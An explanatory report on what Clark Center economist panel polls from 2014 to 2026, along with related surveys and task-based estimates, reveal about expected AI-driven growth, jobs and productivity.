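# What economist surveys show about expected AI-driven growth: the Clark Center (formerly IGM) panels

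## What are the Clark Center panels, and how should their polls be read?

The Clark Center panels are standing groups of academic economists in the United States and Europe. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polls them on economic policy. Panellists vote on whether they agree with short statements, for instance that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. The Center publishes each vote under the panellist's name. Journalists often cite the results as a summary of expert opinion, as Kozlowski and Van Gunten note in *Are economists overconfident?* (2023). Since 2017, several statements have been about artificial intelligence (AI), automation, jobs and growth.

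### Who runs the polls and who votes

The US panel began in September 2011 and the European one in December 2016. Both started under Chicago Booth's Initiative on Global Markets, so they appear in older papers as the IGM Forum or the IGM panel. Around 2023, Booth announced that a gift in memory of Kent Clark, a Booth graduate and former Goldman Sachs partner, would turn the initiative into the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets. Booth professors Eric Budish and Anil Kashyap co-direct it, and Kashyap also votes on the US panel.

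The US and European panels together have over 80 economists, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page. All are senior faculty at leading research universities. The US panel started with 41 members from seven departments (Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale), and the Clark Center added ten more after two years. Some have since left, and the 2023 poll on AI again lists 41 names, now including economists at Columbia and Northwestern. The European panel covers more institutions. *Male and female voices in economics* (Sievertsen and Smith, 2022) counted 51 European panellists at 29 institutions and 53 American panellists at nine. Even so, four universities had awarded 55% of the European panel's doctorates and 76% of the American panel's.

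The organisers chose the members by hand. In their launch text, which the blog Adam Smith, Esq. reproduced, they describe looking for distinguished people from the major areas of economics, of different ages, regions and political parties. They also defend the panel's size on statistical grounds, arguing that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a larger population if the sample is representative. But Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, point out that the panel is not a random sample, and they limit their conclusions to the profession's mainstream elite. Opinion may well be more varied outside the top departments.

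The panellists were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Sievertsen and Smith sorted them by specialism into seven fields: development, finance, industrial organisation, international economics, labour, macroeconomics and public economics. A few members, such as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, have studied automation for years. Most know a great deal about growth, labour markets or past technologies but have no particular expertise in what AI systems can do.

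### How a poll works

Panellists and members of the public can suggest poll topics. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) reports that panellists usually see a draft statement in advance and can object to vague wording. Panellists received a statement every week in the first years, and later about two a month.

The Clark Center's 2023 poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, is typical. Its first statement was that the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe during the two decades after that. Panellists answered "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree", rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 10, and could add a comment. They could also choose "no opinion" or not reply. A simple count gives the same weight to Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton, who agreed with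 confidence 8, and Darrell Duffie of Stanford, who agreed with confidence 1.

In the launch material, "uncertain" was for panellists who know the subject and find the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" was for those who do not feel qualified to judge. Panellists have not always followed this distinction. Richard Thaler of Chicago voted "uncertain" in 2023 with confidence 1 and the comment "Seems unlikely but who knows?" In its 2014 poll *Innovation and Growth*, the Clark Center asked whether future innovation would fall short of what is needed to keep growth as high as over the past 150 years. Acemoglu wrote that the right answer was "uncertain", but voted "disagree" at confidence 10 to make the point that there is little basis for thinking humanity is running out of ideas. The comments are therefore worth reading alongside the charts.

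Each poll's results page has two charts, one showing unweighted vote shares and one weighting votes by confidence, followed by a list of panellists' names, votes and comments. Each panellist also has a public voting history. When the US panel expanded, the Center invited the panel's original members to say where they would now vote differently, and several did. The Center recorded these "revotes" in their voting histories but did not change the original charts, so each chart shows the panel's opinion at the time of the poll.

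The meaning of a vote depends heavily on the adjective in the poll's statement. In September 2022 the Center limited itself to two words for the size of an effect. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to "make a difference that matters for the behavior involved". It is "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts could disagree about whether it is substantial. These definitions were an improvement on the earlier polls, whose panellists often complained about undefined words such as "greatly", but neither contains a number. Two panellists can therefore both vote "agree" even if one considers an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year substantial and the other requires two points.

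### Confidence weighting

In the weighted chart, each vote counts in proportion to the confidence attached to it:

weighted share of an answer = (sum of the confidence scores of those who gave it) ÷ (sum of all confidence scores)

Suppose three panellists vote. Two agree, with confidence 8 and 2, and the third votes "uncertain", with confidence 10. Unweighted agreement is two votes out of three, or 67%. Weighted agreement is (8 + 2) ÷ (8 + 2 + 10), or 50%.

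A panellist can vote "uncertain" with confidence 10, because the score measures confidence in the answer, and the answer can be that nobody knows. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted this way in 2023 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." She reasoned that AI replaces some jobs and not others, so only an analysis of the whole economy could settle the question, and she found no existing one convincing. In the 2014 innovation poll, six panellists voted "uncertain" with confidence 10.

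Such votes are the exception. Sievertsen and Smith found an average confidence of 4.6 for "uncertain" votes and 8.0 for votes of strong agreement or disagreement, so weighting usually shrinks the uncertain share. On questions about the distant future it can do the opposite. In the 2014 poll, 22 of the 45 listed panellists, or 49%, were uncertain, but their weighted share was 59%. Most of that rise comes from excluding the six panellists who chose "no opinion", which carries no confidence score. Among the other 39, the uncertain share is 56% before weighting. Weighted and unweighted shares are comparable only if both are calculated from the same panellists.

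### What the statements are about: growth rates

The AI statements mostly concern growth in real income per person. Forecasts also use related measures, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year, and its growth is the yearly percentage rise, normally adjusted for inflation. Part of that rise may come from population growth. If GDP grows by 2.5% and the population by 0.5%, income per person grows by about 2%.

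Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because they and their equipment are used to better effect. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the latter. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists calculate its growth as what remains once they have subtracted the contribution of both:

TFP growth = GDP growth − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of hours worked

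Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third. If GDP grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, TFP growth is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. A forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to TFP growth generally implies a larger increase in GDP growth, because better technology also makes more investment worthwhile.

A technology can raise the *level* of income without permanently changing its *growth rate*. If an economy has an income of 100 that grows by 2% a year, AI might make everyone 10% more productive over ten years, after which growth returns to 2%, or it might raise growth to 3% permanently. Income after ten years would be about 134 in both cases, but after thirty years it would be 199 in the first and 243 in the second. The dates in a poll statement therefore affect which gains count. The 2023 poll concerned growth in the two decades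 *after* ten years of AI use, so a one-off gain completed within the first ten years would not have counted.

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Income doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time for income to double | Income after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 4% | 18 years | 148 |
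| 10% | 7 years | 259 |
| 30% | under 3 years | 1,379 |

In a comment on the 2014 poll, Abhijit Banerjee of MIT put average growth per person over the past 150 years at 1.7–1.8%, a pace at which income doubles about every 40 years. A rise from 2% to 4% would be enormous by historical standards, and a panellist who expected it would surely call it substantial, but a panellist who expected a rise from 2% to 2.5% might use the same word.

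### How far the panels agree, and whether they are right

Gordon and Dahl studied the US panel's first 80 questions, up to October 2012, and counted how often a panellist took the side opposite to the consensus. Only 6% of responses opposed the consensus, and on 32 of the questions none did. This test is lenient because an "uncertain" vote does not count as dissent. For example, one question about the Federal Reserve counts as having a consensus even though 41% were uncertain and 54% disagreed with the statement to some degree. If any answer other than the most common one counts as a deviation, the figure rises from 6% to 30%.

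Gordon and Dahl's most relevant finding for AI concerns the state of the evidence. They judged how much academic literature existed on each question. Questions with a large literature had an "uncertain" share 25 percentage points lower than questions with none, and a dissenting share 8 percentage points lower. Confidence was more than a point higher. In 2023 there was very little research on how modern AI affects economic growth, so one would expect many "uncertain" votes from this panel, whatever its members privately thought of the technology.

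Gordon and Dahl also concluded that the panel has no liberal and conservative camps, but Van Gunten and colleagues disagreed. They suspected that the high consensus was partly due to "softball" questions with textbook answers, such as whether vaccine refusal imposes costs on others. Using a longer record of nearly 200 questions, they found a common scale in panellists' answers, running from support for free markets to support for government intervention, that explained 10–12% of the variation in votes. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a scale that strong. Panellists' positions on it also matched their departments and party ties. The two findings are compatible, since the economists agree on most things while politics predicts part of their disagreement on stimulus spending or the minimum wage. A statement about AI and growth does not fall neatly on that scale, so politics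 is probably a smaller concern here than it would be for a poll on bailouts.

The confidence scores deserve more suspicion. Kozlowski and Van Gunten found that panellists with ideologically consistent views are more certain than their colleagues, but only on topics close to the divide between markets and intervention. Across 396 questions, Sievertsen and Smith found that men rated their confidence 0.46 points higher than comparable women did, and were 8.5 percentage points more likely to express a strong opinion. Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, trace the gap in confidence to questions outside women's own fields, while Sievertsen and Smith find it within those fields as well. Either way, the weighted chart gives extra influence to people inclined to sound sure, and this research doesn't show that they are right more often. Where the weighted and unweighted results differ, the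 weighted results are therefore not necessarily a better guide.

All these studies measure agreement or confidence, but accuracy is much harder to assess. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Research idea evaluate the IGM Economic Experts Panel*, one participant argued that objective scoring is impossible because the interesting statements are about cause and effect, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the cause. Others were more hopeful, and one proposed pairing every statement with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The objection seems right for many of the polls, including those on AI. Even if growth doubled, economists would still have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI. The 2023 statement also can't be checked for years, because it concerns growth between about 2033 and 2053.

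## What have the panels said about AI, growth and jobs since 2017?

The Clark Center began polling its panels on AI in 2017, but its 2014 US poll on innovation is a useful baseline. Panellists voted on a statement that future innovations would "not be transformational enough" to keep growth over the next century as high as before, so agreeing was the pessimistic answer. Three agreed, 14 disagreed and 22 were uncertain. Weighted by the confidence scores that the Clark Center lists beside each vote, the shares were 7%, 33% and 59%. The 2017 and 2023 percentages below are calculated the same way, with strong and ordinary agreement combined.

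*Will Future Innovation Help Us Live Long and Prosper?*, an article in Chicago Booth Review, reports that the uncertain share was unusually high for this panel. Nancy Stokey of Chicago, who answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, called views on the subject "pure speculation". Most panelists who took a side expected innovation to keep up.

### 2017: robots, unemployment and compensation

In 2017 the Center put two statements about robots and AI to both panels. The first was that, with labor market institutions and job training held fixed, rising use of these technologies was likely to "increase substantially" the number of people in advanced countries who stay unemployed for long periods. The US panel was divided. In the Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, 16 of its 37 voters agreed, 12 were uncertain and nine disagreed (43%, 31% and 26% after weighting).

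The opening condition shaped many of the answers. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed, but added that suitable institutions and retraining could soften the effect considerably. Thaler could not make sense of a world in which people create tools and nobody learns to use them. Robert Shimer of Chicago disagreed for a different reason. With institutions fixed, he expected wages and labour force participation to fall for some workers, but he did not expect unemployment to rise. William Nordhaus of Yale strongly disagreed, though only for "at least the next 20 years".

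In Europe, 37 of the 50 listed panellists responded, and few of their comments endorsed the statement outright. Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics (LSE) wrote that jobs often move between sectors without large rises in unemployment. Jordi Galí of the Barcelona GSE thought the statement must be true in the short run, unless overall demand was growing fast enough to reabsorb the workers. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin objected to the wording because ruling out any response from training or labour markets "loads the question in direction of unemployment", as the Clark Center records.

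The second statement was that robots and AI were likely to create benefits large enough that they "could be used to compensate" substantially harmed workers for their lost wages. On the US panel, 33 of 37 voters agreed (a weighted 89%), and the other four were uncertain.

That near-unanimity depends on the word "could". Thaler and Kenneth Judd of Stanford both called it the key word. Angus Deaton of Princeton strongly agreed at confidence 10 and added, "Not that they will." Autor thought the losers almost surely would not be compensated, and several others who agreed with the statement had similar doubts about the politics. The statement is close to what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Kevin O'Rourke of Oxford, on the European panel, commented, "Kaldor-Hicks: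 seriously?" On growth, the vote shows only that most US panellists expected total gains to exceed displaced workers' losses, not how large those gains would be or how soon they would come.

### 2023: the first votes on AI and growth

The first statement in the 2023 poll was directly about growth, predicting "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the two decades after ten years of AI use.

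The two panels gave almost the same answer. On the US panel, 18 of 38 voters agreed, 19 were uncertain and one (Nordhaus) disagreed, or 46%, 50% and 4% after weighting. On the European panel, 17 of 39 agreed, 21 were uncertain and one (Nicholas Bloom of Stanford) disagreed, or 42%, 53% and 5% after weighting. Average confidence on the US panel was only 4.6 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the 2017 statement on compensation.

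Bloom strongly disagreed, with confidence 10, and gave the fullest argument against. He said that GDP growth had slowed since the 1950s despite an era of amazing innovations, and that ten years is "far too fast for any big invention to change GDP". His last point doesn't fit the statement well, because the statement is about growth after those ten years. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley started from much the same premise but voted the other way. He calculated that the statement covered 2033 to 2053 and found this "about right", given how long economies took to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies (those that most industries end up using, like electricity).

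Acemoglu was uncertain. In his Clark Center comment, he accepted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seemed capable of making people more productive, but he saw no evidence that firms could use them effectively in production. He also said that past applications had often disappointed and that the current direction of AI was "distorted". Nordhaus left no comment on the growth statements, but in a separate 2023 poll on jobs and inequality he wrote that people were exaggerating AI's effect on the wider economy over the next decade.

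Many panelists who voted "uncertain" in 2023 were less sure about the size of the effect than about its direction. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin, for example, thought the effect was most likely positive but did not believe anyone could know that it would be substantial. Eric Maskin of Harvard, who also voted "uncertain", expected AI to raise growth very substantially eventually, though perhaps not within ten years. Others doubted the direction too, including Autor, who wrote that AI might speed up scientific breakthroughs but "may also spur social chaos".

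The second statement was that AI's impact on growth would be "substantially bigger" than the internet's over the previous two decades. On the US panel, 20% agreed, 69% were uncertain and 11% disagreed (eight, 25 and five voters). The European shares were 15%, 76% and 9% (five, 31 and three). Thaler disagreed, at confidence 1, asking why AI should "move the needle" when the internet and the smartphone together had not. But many panellists did not know what the internet had done for growth. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute and Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth, both on the European panel, gave this as a reason for being uncertain, so part of the "uncertain" share reflects an unsettled argument about the internet's effect on growth.

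The votes in favour also need careful interpretation. Acemoglu, Autor and Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth agreed that AI would have the bigger impact, although none of them had agreed that it would raise growth substantially. Autor's comment partly explains the mismatch. He considered AI "potentially" a bigger deal than the internet in industrialised countries, but was unsure whether it would speed up growth, because of the harm it could do. Acemoglu's comment was about emerging economies, which the statement did not cover.

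### An increase compared with what?

John Vickers of Oxford agreed with the first 2023 statement, assuming that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona also agreed. He wrote that there would "certainly" be more growth than without AI, but that whether growth would be higher than in past decades "remains uncertain". Both comments are in the Clark Center's list of European responses.

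An economist with a single forecast could vote "agree" on the first reading and "disagree" on the second. Suppose income per person has been growing by 1.8% a year, and that ageing populations and slower research would bring this down to 1.1% without AI. If AI adds 0.7 percentage points, growth stays at 1.8%, which is more than 50% higher than it would be without AI but no higher than in the past.

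The words "will lead to" support Vickers's reading, since they describe what AI causes. But Bloom evidently had the historical record in mind, and Charles Wyplosz of the Graduate Institute in Geneva seems to have done so too, asking, "Where did social media growth effect go?" Their evidence is much stronger on the historical reading. Growth slowed while computers and the internet spread, but it might have slowed more without them, so the slowdown alone doesn't show how much they added. The 2014 statement avoided this ambiguity by using the past 150 years as its benchmark. In the AI polls, panellists who agree do not necessarily expect faster growth than today's.

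### Late 2025: did opinion move?

In late 2025 the Center asked both panels again, this time whether they agreed that "adoption of artificial intelligence" would substantially increase growth in real income per person in the US and Western Europe "over the next ten years". The US panel then had 45 listed members, and the Center marks none of them as having missed the poll.

After weighting, 4% of US responses in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* were "strongly agree" and 42% were "agree". The European shares were 2% and 42%. The table compares the combined shares with those for 2023.

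| Panel and year | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, late 2025 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2023 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, late 2025 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

Agreement hardly changed. Two economists could account for the rise in US disagreement from 4% to 8%, because a vote of average confidence counts for about two percentage points on a panel of 45.

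The US panel's membership had also changed. Ten of the 45 members were not on the 2023 list, including Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth, who studies productivity, and six economists had left. The departures make little difference, since two of the six had agreed in 2023, two had been uncertain and two had not voted. Without them, the 2023 shares would have been 45%, 51% and 5%. The ten new members could have hidden a change in the remaining members' views, or made it look as if those views had changed.

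The change of dates is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. The first poll concerned growth between about 2033 and 2053, and the second growth up to about 2035, so the two periods barely overlap. Anyone who believes, like Eichengreen, that economies take a decade or more to adapt to a new technology should have found the second statement harder to accept, so equal agreement with it would suggest growing optimism. But this is true only if panellists read the dates closely, and some apparently did not. In 2023 Bloom remarked that ten years is too fast, and Kaplan that the net effect "in next ten years" was promising but uncertain, which suggests that both were already thinking about the nearer period. On balance the polls show no clear change in opinion, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

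At least two well-known panellists changed their votes, in opposite directions. Blanchard moved from "uncertain" to "agree" and gave a size for the effect. Acemoglu moved from "uncertain" to join the few who disagreed. He wrote that substantial growth requires applications that make people more productive, and "these aren't around yet". Once they existed, firms would need time to perfect them and fit them into complex organisations. Syverson expected substantial gains and warned that official statistics would probably understate them at first and overstate them later.

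Other comments from 2025 show that a vote can reflect a panelist's forecast only loosely. Darrell Duffie "clicked 'agree'" because income was higher in his median scenario, despite his uncertainty around it. James Stock of Harvard said that his answer was about national income, which includes corporate profits, and that he was less confident about even the direction of the effect on personal income. Readers who take "per capita income" to mean what households receive would therefore misread his vote.

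### Jobs, earnings and education

In the separate 2023 poll on jobs and inequality, 32 members of the US panel responded to three statements. These were that, over ten years, AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, make the returns to education substantially more uncertain, and have a "measurable" impact in increasing income inequality. According to the Chicago Booth Review, Acemoglu agreed with the statement on inequality because he expected displacement to fall mostly on less educated, lower-paid workers. Autor thought AI slightly more likely to reduce inequality, according to the Clark Center.

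In May 2026 the Center repeated the first two statements word for word and replaced the third with one on unemployment. Of the 45 US panellists, 41 answered. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) gives the weighted results. 51% agreed that there would be a negative impact on high-skilled earnings, 36% were uncertain and 13% disagreed. 69% agreed that returns to education would become more uncertain. Only 9% agreed that AI would lead to a substantial rise in unemployment rates within ten years, while a quarter disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain.

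That 9% is not directly comparable with the 43% of 2017, so the difference does not show that economists had stopped worrying about jobs. The 2017 statement included robots, had no deadline and assumed no change in training or labour market institutions. It was also about long-term unemployment, which can rise sharply while the overall rate moves little. In a workforce of 100 million with four million unemployed, one million of them for a long time, a doubling of long-term unemployment would raise the overall rate only from 4% to 5%. The 2026 statement was about the overall rate and allowed for responses by governments, firms and workers.

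Unemployment rates also leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth commented in 2026 that technologies that displace workers have historically reduced labour-force participation instead of raising unemployment. Stock expected the same pattern this time, though he added "but who knows". Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. A panellist can therefore reject the unemployment statement and still expect serious harm to workers.

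The panellists read the early evidence on jobs differently. Syverson saw no sign of lower earnings for high-skilled workers, while José Scheinkman of Columbia pointed to falling demand for new entrants in many sectors that AI affects. In 2023, Acemoglu had thought that higher education would most likely remain protected from AI, but he now wrote that AI was creating "huge uncertainty" about jobs, which would affect education even if high-skilled workers did well.

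### Other polls in 2026

The late 2025 poll on AI and growth appears to be the latest on that subject. In late November 2026, the newest US polls on the Clark Center's page covered Social Security, work permits for foreign graduates and populism, among other subjects, but none was about AI and growth.

Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), an asset manager's newsletter, reports that nearly 60% of the economists in a February 2026 Clark Center poll thought AI's likely effect on the neutral real interest rate would be negligible. This is the inflation-adjusted rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Expectations of much faster growth would normally raise it, so the result fits modest growth expectations. But a respondent could also give this answer after concluding that AI would push the rate up in some ways and down in others.

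In autumn 2026 the Clark Center asked its separate finance panel about the financial risks of the AI boom. Its *AI Risks* (2026) traces these risks to high valuations, heavy concentration and circular financing between AI companies. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Kaplan agrees that the risk is probably real but thinks the expected benefits are well worth it, while John Cochrane of Stanford sees greater danger in shocks that hit many industries at once, such as wars and financial crises.

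Macroeconomists in another Booth survey, run with the *Financial Times* and dated 30 November 2026, expected US growth to continue and saw little risk of a recession soon. They thought a collapse in AI spending would be the likely cause of the next recession, as the economics blog Econbrowser reports in *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

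## How much extra growth do economists expect when they give numbers?

In late 2025, a little under half of each Clark Center panel agreed that AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years, but panellists who agreed could have had very different forecasts in mind. For example, if income per person would grow by 2% a year without AI, it would rise from 100 to 122 in ten years. It would reach 128 if AI added half a percentage point to annual growth, and 311 if AI added ten percentage points.

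### Blanchard's half a point

In the late 2025 poll, one economist, Blanchard, gave a number in his comment. According to the Clark Center, he thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by at least 0.5%, though not necessarily output growth. He evidently meant half a percentage point a year.

This is only a lower bound, so Blanchard's median forecast could be 0.6 points or three. But he also voted "agree", so he presumably considers about half a point substantial. That is the poll's best clue to what "substantial" means in numbers, though it comes from only one panellist. Half a point would be a large change by historical standards, adding more than a quarter to Banerjee's long-run average of 1.7–1.8% a year.

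His distinction between productivity and output matters because output growth is roughly productivity growth (growth in output per hour) plus growth in hours worked. If AI raises productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points but firms use part of the gain to cut hours, lowering growth in hours by 0.3 points, output growth rises by only 0.2 points.

Aaron Edlin of Berkeley gave reasons for not naming a number. He thought AI might raise productivity but might also lower it by leading to less education. He also thought future systems might learn from junk data that earlier systems had produced.

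### The task-based estimates

The best-known published estimates add up the savings from AI task by task. If a task accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 1% fewer resources, which is a TFP gain of about 1%. In general:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

To use the formula, economists estimate the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share that AI could do or help with ("exposed" tasks) by the fraction of those where using AI is profitable. They multiply the cost saving by labour's share of the value produced, because the saving applies to labour.

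Two papers from 2024, one by Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, use this formula and reach results that differ by a factor of ten. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, lists their inputs side by side. In the order just described, the calculations are:

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

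Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%

Both results are ten-year totals, which come to about 0.07 percentage points per year for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's ten-year total is almost the same number as Aghion and Bunel's yearly rate, so quoting the figures without the period each covers can make the estimates look similar when they differ about tenfold.

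Most of the gap comes from the share of tasks on which the economists expect AI to be worth using, rather than from how much they expect it to save on each task. Acemoglu expects 20% of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI and 23% of those to be profitable to hand over to it, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Aghion and Bunel put the share at 30%, more than six times as large, but their saving on each task is only about one and a half times his. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs in turn raises the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.0% with their exposure figure, then to 4.3% with their profitability figure, 6.4% with their cost saving and 6.8% with their labour share.

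These are gains in TFP, so the eventual effect on GDP would be larger. Once capital has had time to grow in step with output, the extra GDP growth equals the extra TFP growth divided by (1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points become about one point of extra GDP growth a year, and Acemoglu's 0.07 become about 0.1.

### How the inputs have changed since 2024

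Acemoglu's view had changed little by late 2025, when he told the Clark Center that the applications needed for substantial growth did not yet exist. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues have since used a similar formula for three scenarios through 2030, and the MIT Stone Center has added their inputs to its calculator.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
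|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |
| Percentage points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

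Korinek and his colleagues express cost savings as logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80). The table shows these as percentages, so multiplying the figures in their columns gives somewhat less than their published totals.

The modest scenario's inputs and total gain are nearly the same as in Acemoglu's estimate, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten, so the yearly rate is almost twice as high. In the substantial scenario, TFP growth rises by about the half point Blanchard named, although he may have meant output per hour, which would normally rise by more than TFP. Each scenario's result depends on its assumed inputs, so using it as a forecast requires judging whether those inputs are realistic.

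Progress in AI gives some reason to raise the 2024 inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, and evidence that new models can complete longer software tasks. Cheaper models make more tasks profitable to automate, and more capable ones increase the number of exposed tasks. The increase in exposed tasks matters more for Acemoglu's result, because even if firms found AI profitable on every task he counts as exposed, his other inputs would give a gain of only 2.9% over ten years.

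The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, because it covers only savings on tasks that people already do. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development. The formula can't produce a negative number either, so it excludes harms such as the fall in education that Edlin mentions. The yearly rates apply only to the period of each estimate, because the savings are a one-off gain in the level of income unless AI opens up further tasks.

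Some economists who don't use the formula expect growth well above these central estimates. Moll and Imas (2026) consider GDP growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Ordinary growth is about 2%, so this would add two to three points a year, at least four times Blanchard's minimum. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected growth of 2.5%, half a point above the usual medium-term baseline.

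### The Clark Center's own numerical survey

The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey, which the Clark Center runs with the *Financial Times* (FT), do give numbers. In the June 2026 round (Kent Clark Center, *Survey 21*, 2026), 47 respondents estimated unemployment and inflation for 2026, the month when core inflation would fall below 2%, and the probabilities of different starting dates for the next recession.

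On the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn compared the FT-Booth round of 30 November 2026 with the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The median GDP forecasts in the two surveys' November rounds were similar. In the previous Philadelphia round, 32 forecasters expected growth of between 2.1% and 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029 (*Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2026). The FT-Booth respondents' central forecast was therefore probably ordinary growth of a little over 2% a year.

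Chinn also plotted the respondents' average 10th and 90th percentiles, because a median does not show how wide or lopsided the range of possibilities is. A respondent whose 90th percentile is 3% sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will exceed 3%. These percentiles are more informative than the confidence scores in the panel polls, which give no range of growth rates.

The survey covers too short a period to test the ten-year estimates. It also measures something different, because GDP growth includes demand from AI investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, whether or not anyone later uses it productively. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in one year and half of the equipment is imported. GDP growth is then about half a point higher that year. If spending stays at 3% the next year, it adds nothing more to growth, and if it falls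 back to 2%, growth is about half a point lower. Productivity gains do not normally reverse in this way, because firms keep using the methods that let them produce more per hour.

This explains how the same macroeconomists could expect steady growth and still name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. Their most common answer for when that recession would start was 2029 or later. Chinn notes that the largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, and doubts whether financial conditions will sustain the spending. Chinn adds that a collapse might be hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500.

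Forecasters in the financial industry see similar risks. SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, surveyed them in June and July for its *US Economic Survey* (2026). Their median forecast was growth of 2.2% during 2026 and 2.0% during 2027. They listed AI investment among the reasons growth might be higher and a correction in that investment among the reasons it might be lower. Respondents could hold either view without expecting AI to make other firms more productive.

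### Two newspaper surveys

On 18 October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a separate survey of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. In it, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI over the next ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In *金融時報調查* (2026), the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網) called the findings extremely optimistic compared with earlier warnings about AI.

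The 54% measures how widely these economists expect the gains to spread, and "significant" is no more numerical than "substantial". The 54% would include an economist who expects a modest but noticeable gain in every G20 country, but not one who expects an enormous boom confined to the United States and China. The result suggests that most of these economists don't think a country needs its own leading AI companies to benefit, which fits the task-based estimates, where the gains come from using AI.

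The Huxiu article cites World Bank figures showing that global productivity growth slowed from about 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s. The Bank's baseline for the 2020s, which assumes no major technological change, is about 0.8%. An extra half point a year would bring growth almost back to its pace in the 2000s, which many people would call significant, though it would be far from an economic explosion.

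In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published a survey of 16 economists, *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026). The respondents included Acemoglu and Autor (MIT Stone Center, 2026). The survey mainly asked whether AI would improve workers' lives or put them out of work, so it is more relevant to the panels' votes about employment than to the size of any growth effect. It is also weak evidence of what economists in general believe, because the 16 respondents were all prominent and two of them are also on the Clark Center's US panel.

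### What has AI added so far?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 company executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Bloom, the European panel's only dissenter on AI and growth in 2023, was part of the research team. Although 69% of firms were using AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

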